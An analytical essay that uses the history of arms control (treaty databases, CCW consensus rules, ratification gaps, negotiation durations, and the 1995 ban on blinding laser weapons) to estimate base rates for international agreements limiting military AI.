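# Base rates for arms control agreements on emerging technologies and what they predict for AI

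## What is being counted, and how

The legal news service JURIST reported that on 21 November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, failed to agree to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention). They gave an expert group two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal form open. A forecaster judging whether a treaty will follow would usually begin with how similar attempts turned out. European powers agreed to restrict exploding bullets in 1868, and states have since tried to limit poison gas, submarines, bomber aircraft, biological weapons, blinding lasers and cyber operations, often while the technology was still new. Some of these efforts produced treaties that still hold, some produced treaties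 that armies broke in the next war, and some produced no text at all. That history is the main evidence on whether, and how soon, states will agree on limits for artificial intelligence.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a family wants to know whether a builder will finish their extension by Christmas, as promised. They could study the plans and the builder's character, but they could also ask neighbours and learn that, of twenty extensions built nearby in recent years, six were finished on time. The base rate is therefore 30 per cent. A sensible forecast starts there and moves up or down to account for the particulars of this house and builder.

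The hard part is choosing whom to ask. Twenty extensions of mixed sizes may be a poor guide to a two-storey one, but the neighbourhood may have only five two-storey extensions, and with five cases a single different outcome shifts the rate by twenty percentage points. The family will also get too high a rate if it asks only people who now have an extension, because it will miss the projects that owners gave up halfway.

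Arms control has all of these problems, and the last is especially bad because nobody keeps a full list of failed proposals. The choice of class is also open to dispute. The most relevant cases here involve emerging technology, meaning a weapon or military capability that was new or not yet widely deployed when someone first proposed limits on it. Novelty seems to make agreement harder in some ways and easier in others. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments unsure of a new weapon's value tend to keep the option of using it, and that they often misjudge how it will develop. They add that a ban may be easier to agree on before armed forces have adopted a weapon and begun to rely on it.

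Lamberth and Scharre think the closest match for military AI is the industrial-age weapons of around 1900. The leading military powers met more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss those weapons. Someone who thinks of AI chiefly as software might look to cyber operations instead, and someone worried about machines killing civilians might look to landmines. History doesn't settle which of them is right, so it is safer to take cases from several of these families and see whether the answer changes.

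### Kinds of agreement

An arms control agreement is an agreement between states, legally binding or not, that limits the development, production, possession, deployment or use of a weapon. This definition covers very different commitments by governments.

A ban on possession is the most demanding kind, because a state must give up weapons it already holds. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are bans of this kind and prohibit developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. A ban on use lets states keep their arsenals. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would stop binding them if any country broke it. Such a reservation makes sense only for a state that intends to keep weapons for retaliation.

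Numerical limits permit a weapon but cap its quantity. The United States made several such agreements on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union and later Russia, including SALT I in 1972 and New START. Each needed only two governments to agree, so they are an imperfect guide to AI, which many countries and companies can develop.

Non-binding norms rest on political promises, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which governments limit exports of certain classes of missile. Restraint can also arise without any text, as when the two superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Such restraint has no adoption date or list of parties, so any count that starts from texts will miss it.

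The record includes non-binding norms as well as binding treaties, although counting only treaties would be simpler. Lamberth and Scharre judge that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that states comply mainly because they fear rivals will answer a violation in kind. They support the point about legal status with a handful of examples, contrasting binding rules on gas, which failed in the First World War, with the non-binding missile regime. These examples are weak evidence for a general law, but they are enough to justify including non-binding norms.

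### From proposal to law

A treaty begins as a proposal, when a state or an international body formally asks for limits on a weapon. Other governments can ignore it. If enough of them are interested, they agree on a mandate, which instructs a conference or working group to negotiate. Delegates then bargain over a draft until they adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content. After adoption the wording is final, but the treaty does not yet bind any state.

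The next step is signature. When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not establish a state's consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing only obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which for many governments requires a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

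Finally, the treaty enters into force, normally once a set number of states have ratified it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires twenty ratifications and a further wait of six months (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2005). States adopted the convention in 1980 and opened it for signature in April 1981, and it entered into force in 1983. Even after it enters into force, a treaty binds only the states that have joined it.

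### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Several of the cases passed through this convention, the CCW for short. Its main treaty contains general provisions, such as how to join and how to add new rules, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons, as UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. The table gives the number of parties to each protocol as of March 2025, from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties*; the convention itself had 128.

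| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 1980 | 1983 | 121 |
| II | Landmines and booby traps | 1980 | 1983 | 96 |
| II, amended | The same, with stricter rules | 1996 | 1998 | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 1983 | 117 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 1998 | 111 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 2006 | 99 |

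Any party may propose a further protocol. Under Article 8, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on the proposal if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, want one. The conference decides by consensus, so any one participating state can block a decision by objecting.

The legal basis for that rule is weak. Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and they adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), by the political scientist Elvira Rosert, reports that delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to do so. The conferences' own rules do not specify a voting method either, since Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers back to Article 8. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that the failure to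 decide in 1980 had set no rule and that the conference could choose another procedure. Rosert recommends a two-thirds majority as a fallback.

In practice, however, the parties have decided by consensus. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement at that year's review conference that they had always proceeded this way and had never taken a decision by vote. They still followed this practice for the decision of November 2026.

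Consensus requires less than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that it means no state formally objects, so a government can let a text pass while disliking parts of it, then decline to join the treaty. New rules are still hard to adopt by consensus. A few countries were able to stop progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the 2021 review conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for restrictions on both. The number of open objectors probably understates the opposition. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects.

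A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it brings the countries with large arsenals into the negotiations. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty chose a conference that could decide by vote, and it adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

The dates in the table show that the CCW produced further rules after its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States tightened the rules on mines in 1996, extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted Protocol V on 28 November 2003. Protocol V is legally binding and covers shells, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or that armies left behind. A party to a conflict must take responsibility for such remnants in territory under its control. Critics nonetheless often describe the CCW as barren. Paul Hannon, a reader commenting on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*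 (Løvold, 2026), an account of the November 2026 conference, wrote that the body had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995".

But Hannon wrote "of substance", and Rosert likewise calls Protocol V "fairly weak" because it leaves clearance to the contaminated country rather than to whoever fired the munitions. It also prohibits no weapon. The claim is therefore false if it covers all binding texts, the latest of which dates from 2003, but true if it covers only bans on a new category of weapon, the latest of which dates from 1995. Protocol V hardly matters for a base rate on emerging technology anyway, since unexploded shells are an old problem.

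### Two durations and five tests

Protocol V also shows why one measure of speed is not enough. Governments submitted proposals on explosive remnants to a preparatory meeting in December 2000, and a year later the review conference set up the expert group that produced the text. The text was adopted about three years after the proposals and just under two years after the group was created. Each case below therefore has two durations where the dates allow. Time from proposal starts with the first formal proposal by a state or international body, and time from mandate starts with the decision to negotiate. Both end when a text is adopted.

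Time from mandate is the shorter figure because it leaves out the years that advocates spend persuading governments to negotiate. A forecast made before any mandate exists needs to include those years. Both durations stop at adoption, so neither covers the wait for ratifications, which lasted another three years for Protocol V. An attempt that has produced no text has neither duration, only the time elapsed so far. Leaving such attempts out of an average would make arms control look faster than it is.

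Outcomes need more than one measure as well. Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum on which most agreements fall somewhere in the middle. That is fair, but a spectrum is hard to count. Five yes-or-no tests make the cases comparable:

1. States have adopted a text.
2. The text is legally binding and in force.
3. It binds the leading military powers.
4. Someone other than the state concerned verifies compliance.
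5. States' behaviour has kept to it.

An agreement can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In 2001 states set out to negotiate a binding instrument on the illicit trade in small arms but adopted a non-binding political programme instead. The 1997 landmine ban is binding and in force, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, the United States, China, Russia and twenty-nine other countries are outside it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept biological weapons. Both treaties could be called successes or failures without getting a fact wrong, and neither label would show whether the owners of a weapon stayed out of the treaty or joined it and cheated.

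The Chemical Weapons Convention uses inspectors for verification, which meets the fourth test. The early US–Soviet nuclear treaties also meet it, because each side used its own intelligence to check the other. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions do not meet it, because governments report on themselves. These bans require states to be open about destroying their stocks but do not require inspections.

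The behaviour test needs the most care. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas delivered by projectiles, and at Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters. Lamberth and Scharre consider that attack technically allowable, while the Council on Foreign Relations describes the wartime use of chemical weapons in general as a flagrant violation. Both can be right, because an army can comply with the wording of a ban and still defeat its purpose. A simple yes or no would hide that. A "yes" is also provisional, because secret programmes come to light late, if at all.

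Good behaviour does not prove that the agreement caused it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and states might have left some of those alone without any treaty. The fifth test therefore records only what states did, not why they did it. Each case history below ends with its dates, its two durations where they exist, and its results on the five tests.

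## What databases of treaties show

Several research groups have compiled long lists of treaties. None applied the five tests exactly, but their work gives rough figures for how often agreements provide for verification, how often states sign without ratifying, how often agreements succeed and how long negotiations last. Most of the lists contain only treaties that exist, which limits their use for forecasting.

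### Oversight in 128 agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements. The earliest dates from 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, and the latest from 2021. The first version of the database dates from June 2024 and an extended one from June 2025, according to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Separate files record which weapons and facilities each agreement covers and how compliance is checked.

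In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day online research sprint in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with the data. The centre's *AMC Data* puts the number of teams at more than 20. Some teams later wrote short posts that give their main figures but little of the coding behind them. They had time to count the entries in the data, but hardly enough to check them against the treaties.

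*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, inspectors or others have a right to check what a state is doing. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with each other, and at the lowest there is no provision for oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements fall into the lowest level, more than into any other. The paper's heading for this result refers to 40 per cent of "regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, and several agreements can cover the same weapon.

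Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used the file on verification in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and counted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. This means that about 26 per cent of the agreements on the full list have met the fourth test, at least on paper. The share must be higher among agreements made since 1959, because none of the 33 is older than that.

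The two teams describe the inspectors differently. Wan and colleagues define their top level by the presence of an independent body, and their examples include SALT, START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF). But under these treaties the parties checked each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspecting each other was the most common arrangement, accounting for 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. International institutions supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of the multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones.

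These percentages must be shares of individual mechanisms rather than of treaties, since no fraction of 33 or fewer treaties comes to 4.9 per cent. A treaty with many inspection clauses therefore counts many times, and the most elaborate treaties dominate the result. The broad pattern is still plausible, because it is easier for two governments to arrange visits to each other's factories than for a hundred governments to arrange thousands of such visits.

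### The decline of verified agreements

Verified agreements cluster in time. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the two was New START, and the other was probably the Iran nuclear deal, which would explain why the verification file ends in 2015.

Of the older agreements, the INF treaty collapsed in 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last binding arrangement for transparency about US and Russian strategic forces, as Rakotoarimanga noted in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026). Wan and colleagues saw no sign of a successor.

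The team attributes the surge of the 1990s to an unusual political moment, in which former adversaries trusted each other but still felt vulnerable. That may be right, but the team didn't test it against other explanations. Its post also doesn't compare the number of verified agreements with the total concluded in each decade, so it's unclear whether states lost interest in verification after 2000 or concluded fewer arms control agreements of every kind.

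Inspections continue under existing agreements, but new agreements that provide for them have become rare. The International Atomic Energy Agency still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and the Chemical Weapons Convention still has its inspectorate. For a forecast about AI, the two verified agreements of 2000 to 2019 are probably a better starting point than the one-in-four rate for the whole list, because a single decade contributed so much to that rate.

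### The ratification gap

States sometimes sign a treaty without ratifying it. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses the same 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. The gap is large for only a handful of treaties. In its data, the gap is 28 per cent for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, 27 per cent for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent, or 33 states, for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapon sales. It is 100 per cent for the Iran deal, but only because the negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate.

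In a note on its data, the team warns that some of these figures differ from United Nations records. The UN lists 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories as not yet having ratified it, and 21 of the nuclear ban's 95. That lowers the two gaps to about 17 and 22 per cent. Some of the difference may be due to ratifications since the centre collected its data.

The researchers then tested whether a treaty's design predicts its gap. They compared treaties by the number of verification mechanisms (a stand-in for how intrusive the checks are), whether they had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether they were bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, though treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps.

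This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to include inspections in an AI agreement, since it gives no sign that inspections deter signatories. But a test in which only a few treaties have large gaps can miss all but the strongest relationships. Selection could also hide an effect, because governments that expect their parliaments to reject an intrusive provision may drop it or abandon the talks before anyone signs. The treaties that reach signature would then be the ones governments already expected parliaments to accept, and design would seem not to matter.

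Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found a similar pattern in attempts by the United States and Canada to conclude trade and investment agreements. Most failures came during the talks, and few came at ratification. They suggest that governments abandon talks early when they foresee trouble at home.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also conclude that domestic politics is the main obstacle. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, because their null result cannot establish it. American ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty. Delay makes ratification less likely, because the government that signed a treaty may lose office before the vote.

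### How often agreements succeed

The closest thing to a base rate for success covers only conventional arms in Europe. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, scored 37 agreements since 1918 that limited the quantity or location of conventional forces. Eighteen were successes, four were moderate successes or failures, ten failed, and political change overtook the remaining five. The success rate is therefore 49 per cent, based on one scholar's judgement of each case. Twelve of the agreements are still in effect.

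That figure is less useful for AI than it looks, because Lippert's class is very broad. It includes ceasefires, the demilitarisation of islands and peace treaties imposed on defeated countries. The disarmament of Germany in 1945 counts as a success, but it doesn't show what governments will accept voluntarily. Many other successes concern a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which states agreed in 1921 not to fortify.

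The results change if one counts only agreements in which major powers limited their own arsenals in peacetime, outside an alliance or a peace settlement. Lippert's table includes six: the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF treaty, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. He scores three as moderate, three as failures, and none as a full success. Six cases are very few, and three of the four naval treaties date from the 1930s, when the international order was breaking down. But these six resemble an agreement between AI powers more closely than an agreement not to fortify an island does.

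Lippert also examined how success relates to great-power rivalry, to whether limits apply to a whole country or only to an area, and to how far the parties delegate the running of an agreement to others. In his scores, delegation as a whole correlated only weakly with success, but the involvement of third-party states or international organisations correlated strongly. This may not mean that adding an outside monitor makes an agreement work. Outsiders often enter after a war, when weak or exhausted parties have little choice but to admit them, unlike a great power with secrets to protect.

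Lippert judged whether agreements held, but it is harder to judge whether they changed anything. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a study that they and others published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty with more than two parties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the researchers went through 24,096 records from eleven databases and found 224 evaluations. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to pool them.

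Only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, and security treaties had none. According to the summary, treaties outside trade may not have been studied rigorously enough to demonstrate an effect, so this result does not prove that arms control fails. Arms control is difficult to evaluate in this way because, while researchers can compare child labour before and after countries join a convention on children's rights, they have no similar data for a weapon that nobody built. The restriction to treaties with more than two parties also excludes the US–Soviet nuclear agreements, some of which are among the most closely verified in the record.

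The study also found that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, had better results. Provisions for oversight, transparency and complaints made no detectable difference. If the same were true of arms control treaties, the fourth test would be a poor predictor of the fifth, and the loss of verified agreements would be less serious than Wan and colleagues suggest.

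I would not carry the result over so directly.

The pooled estimate covers human rights and environmental treaties as well as security treaties, and a committee that reads national reports on children's rights has little in common with inspectors who count missiles. Rival states can also threaten to respond to a violation in kind, a sanction that exists outside the treaty's text.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in larger forums had smaller effects, though they call this pattern only suggestive. They suspect that consensus bargaining among many countries gradually weakens the text. The CCW is a large forum that works by consensus.

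### The missing denominator

Most treaty databases list only the attempts that ended in a treaty, so a success rate calculated from them leaves out the attempts that didn't. Lippert's 49 per cent is the success rate among agreements that were reached. A forecast for a proposed AI agreement needs a lower figure, because the proposal may never become an agreement.

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, a dataset by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, lists arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Because it includes proposals that were never signed, it can be used to calculate the share that were. Its public description gives no totals, so a base rate would have to be calculated from the data itself. That rate would also depend on what Kreps counted as a proposal, because a draft treaty submitted to a conference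 is a very different attempt from a line in a president's speech.

Konken and Lee found that about a third of US and Canadian negotiations on investment treaties failed, as did about half of those on trade agreements, which shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. They included a negotiation only if governments had publicly announced it and met in person at least once. They counted it as failed if it produced no agreement, including cases in which the parties had not met for eighteen months and had no plans to meet in the following year. Their paper is a draft, and some counts differ slightly between its text and tables, but not by enough to change these proportions.

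Counting failed negotiations would lower the base rate. If a third of negotiations had failed, Lippert's 37 agreements would have come from about 55 negotiations, and his 18 successes would be 32 per cent of them. If half had failed, the rate would be 24 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the size of the correction, because the economic failure rates may not apply to weapons.

Even this correction leaves out proposals that failed before formal talks began. Konken and Lee regard the full set of proposals as "in effect, unknowable", because officials suggest many ideas that never reach a meeting. The omission is probably worse in arms control, where rivals may not start talks at all. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control agreements to the military secrets that monitoring can expose.

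Konken and Lee's data also include 54 trade and investment framework agreements that the United States signed. These are declarations of a few pages that governments often settle in one or two meetings. Konken and Lee found no failed attempts to reach one, perhaps because the texts contain little that anyone would object to. They also found that these agreements provided little foundation for deeper ones later. Political declarations on AI may be similar, with a high adoption rate that is of little use for predicting a binding treaty.

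The two authors attribute failure mainly to broad agendas and changes of government. Some talks also ended because of outside events. The United States broke off investment talks with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and with Russia in 2014 after its intervention in Crimea. Long negotiations are more exposed to such shocks, which is one reason their length matters.

### How long negotiations take

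Research on how long negotiations take covers many kinds of treaties, of which arms control treaties are a small part. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations that recorded their length, the number of states and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) then analysed 168 agreements, and the researcher Oliver Guest has since used Simonelli's data in forecasting AI agreements.

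Simonelli found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations took longer on security but less time on other subjects. This is an association, and the organisation may not have caused the delay. International bodies may take up security problems when the states concerned are reluctant to. Either way, the finding gives no reason to expect that a UN initiative on military AI would speed up the talks.

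The intended life of an agreement is also related to how long it takes to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, bargaining lasted twice as long for those without a fixed term as for those with a fixed term or an otherwise short expected life. They attribute this to governments bargaining harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Negotiators can therefore reach an agreement faster by making it shorter, but it may then lapse, as New START did when its fixed term ran out. The bans on biological and chemical weapons have no end date.

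The clearest figures on how long negotiations take come from trade. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and finds an average of 28 months from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal. This interval is defined much like time from mandate for a weapons treaty. CCW Protocol V took just under two years by the comparable measure, so the trade average is at least of the right order of magnitude.

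To find out what slows negotiations down, Moser and Rose used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying the time until an event. The hazard is the rate at which negotiations conclude at a given moment, among those still under way. In the model it takes the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can vary over time, each x is a characteristic of the negotiation, and each β measures its effect. A negative β means a lower rate of conclusion and longer talks.

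The estimated coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the hazard, or the rate at which talks conclude, by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. Sixteen countries would conclude at roughly a quarter of the rate of two. Talks between countries from different regions had about half the hazard of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. The sizes of these effects are specific to trade agreements, but the direction of the effect for the number of parties probably carries over to arms control, since every additional government brings demands that the others must accommodate.

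### Unfinished talks and censoring

Moser and Rose's average of 28 months covers only signed agreements, a flaw that affects most figures of this kind. It leaves out negotiations that were still under way when they collected the data, and those are disproportionately the long ones. Statisticians call an observation censored when the event has not yet happened and they know only that the duration exceeds some value.

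Moser and Rose's figures for the global trade rounds are a good example. Governments held these rounds first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and later in the World Trade Organization. The last round was unfinished when Moser and Rose wrote in 2012.

| Round | Began | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
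| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | more than 123 |

The eight completed rounds lasted 32 months on average. Adding Doha raises the average to 42 months, which is still too low because Doha had not ended after 123 months. Counting only the completed rounds leaves out the most recent round, which also had the most participants.

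Survival methods such as the Cox model can handle this problem if researchers keep unfinished negotiations in the sample. They could then record Doha as having gone 123 months without a deal, and would not need to guess when it might end. But these methods cannot recover cases missing from the sample, and Moser and Rose drew their 88 agreements from a list of signed ones.

When there are only a few cases, the median is a simpler remedy. The median for the nine trade rounds is 22 months, the length of the Dillon round, and it will not change however long Doha lasts. This works only if fewer than half the cases are unfinished. Otherwise the median is unknown, and the data give only a minimum for it.

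## The ban on blinding laser weapons

Protocol IV of the CCW prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. When states adopted it in October 1995, two portable lasers capable of this were close to production or sale, but no army had equipped its soldiers with them on any scale. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban almost nine years earlier. The chairman set aside only four half-day sessions for the negotiation.

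### Early proposals

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets by 1986. That year, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a draft resolution at the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend. It would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people, on the ground that they cause unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden then raised the issue at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

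The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, experts discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers, and at the second they examined the lasers' effects on the eye. At the third, in November 1990, they compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC replied that blindness disables people more severely than other wounds and leaves them dependent on others. A writer in Just Security, a law journal, later called this reply "unimpressive". At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries took part in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but most recommended a new CCW protocol.

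An opportunity came in 1993, when France requested a CCW review conference to tighten the rules on landmines. Under pressure from Sweden, the states preparing the conference agreed that their expert group could also consider new protocols once it had made progress on mines. Their letter of December 1993 did not mention lasers. The group first discussed lasers in August 1994 and began negotiating in January 1995.

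By then 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed any protocol. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported that the US delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Under the consensus rule, the US objection alone could have blocked the protocol.

### The American reversal

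The United States had about a dozen laser weapon projects under way. It had sent prototypes of two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them. The project closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to detect and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could also destroy a person's retina from about 900 metres away.

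In the spring of 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco offered a comparable weapon, the Portable Laser Disturber or ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the weapon's main uses. Doswald-Beck believes the two products helped the campaign for a ban, because many ministries had assumed that blinding lasers were decades away, if they ever came.

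Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American programmes in May 1995 and later identified six more. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 1 September, just over three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations.

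China had given no opinion on a laser protocol until 26 September, when its delegate said it was ready to negotiate. The Pentagon announced on 12 October that it was cancelling the rifle-mounted system, and the conference adopted the protocol the next day. Arkin dates the adoption to 6 October, but that was when the drafting committee met in formal session. The talks on landmines, the main purpose of the conference, ended in deadlock.

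### What the protocol bans and permits

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind permanently, and their transfer to any state or armed group. The ban covers blinding of the naked eye and of the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Delegates argued over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state evade the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates added that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions.

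| Activity | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using or transferring a laser weapon designed to blind the unaided eye permanently | Banned |
| Developing, producing or stockpiling such a weapon | Not banned |
| Measuring distances and marking targets | Permitted, with precautions against blinding |
| Dazzling people temporarily | Permitted, with the same precautions |
| Disabling sensors and optical equipment | Permitted, with the same precautions |

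Negotiators added most of the permissions to meet a particular government's objection. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. An earlier draft had prohibited anyone from using laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare. Article 2 instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, and Article 3 exempts incidental blinding. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four countries objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. For lack of time, negotiators also dropped a proposed article on resolving doubts about compliance.

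These compromises left two weaknesses. First, the line between dazzling and blinding depends partly on distance because, as Doswald-Beck observes, any laser that blinds temporarily from far away will blind permanently from closer up. The second weakness concerns binoculars and similar optics, through which a laser passes straight into the eye. Arkin concluded that the protocol prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck replies that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate, so a state could not excuse it as incidental under Article 3. She is probably right about Article 3, but a weapon designed only to blind people looking through binoculars would still fall outside Article 1.

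### Which powers are bound

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to accept it. France was then the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to have joined. The status list in the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* gives these dates for the main military powers:

| State | Consent to be bound |
|---|---|
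| France | 30 June 1998 |
| China | 4 November 1998 |
| United Kingdom | 11 February 1999 |
| India | 2 September 1999 |
| Russia | 9 September 1999 |
| Israel | 30 October 2000 |
| Pakistan | 5 December 2000 |
| United States | 21 January 2009 |

The United States joined the protocol more than thirteen years after adoption, although it had cancelled its leading programme before the vote. Anyone scoring the protocol in 2005 would have recorded that it did not bind the strongest military power. The United States also attached an understanding that others may judge a commander's decisions only on the information reasonably available at the time. Iran, North Korea and South Korea have not joined.

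### What the ban proves

Campaigners regard Protocol IV as proof that states can ban a weapon before they field it. *Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published in 2015 to support a ban on autonomous weapons, makes this case most fully. It argues that fear of proliferation helped persuade armed forces to accept the ban. The ICRC had warned that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so advanced armies would soon have faced the weapon themselves. The report adds that the ban did not hold back other laser technology, despite some governments' fears.

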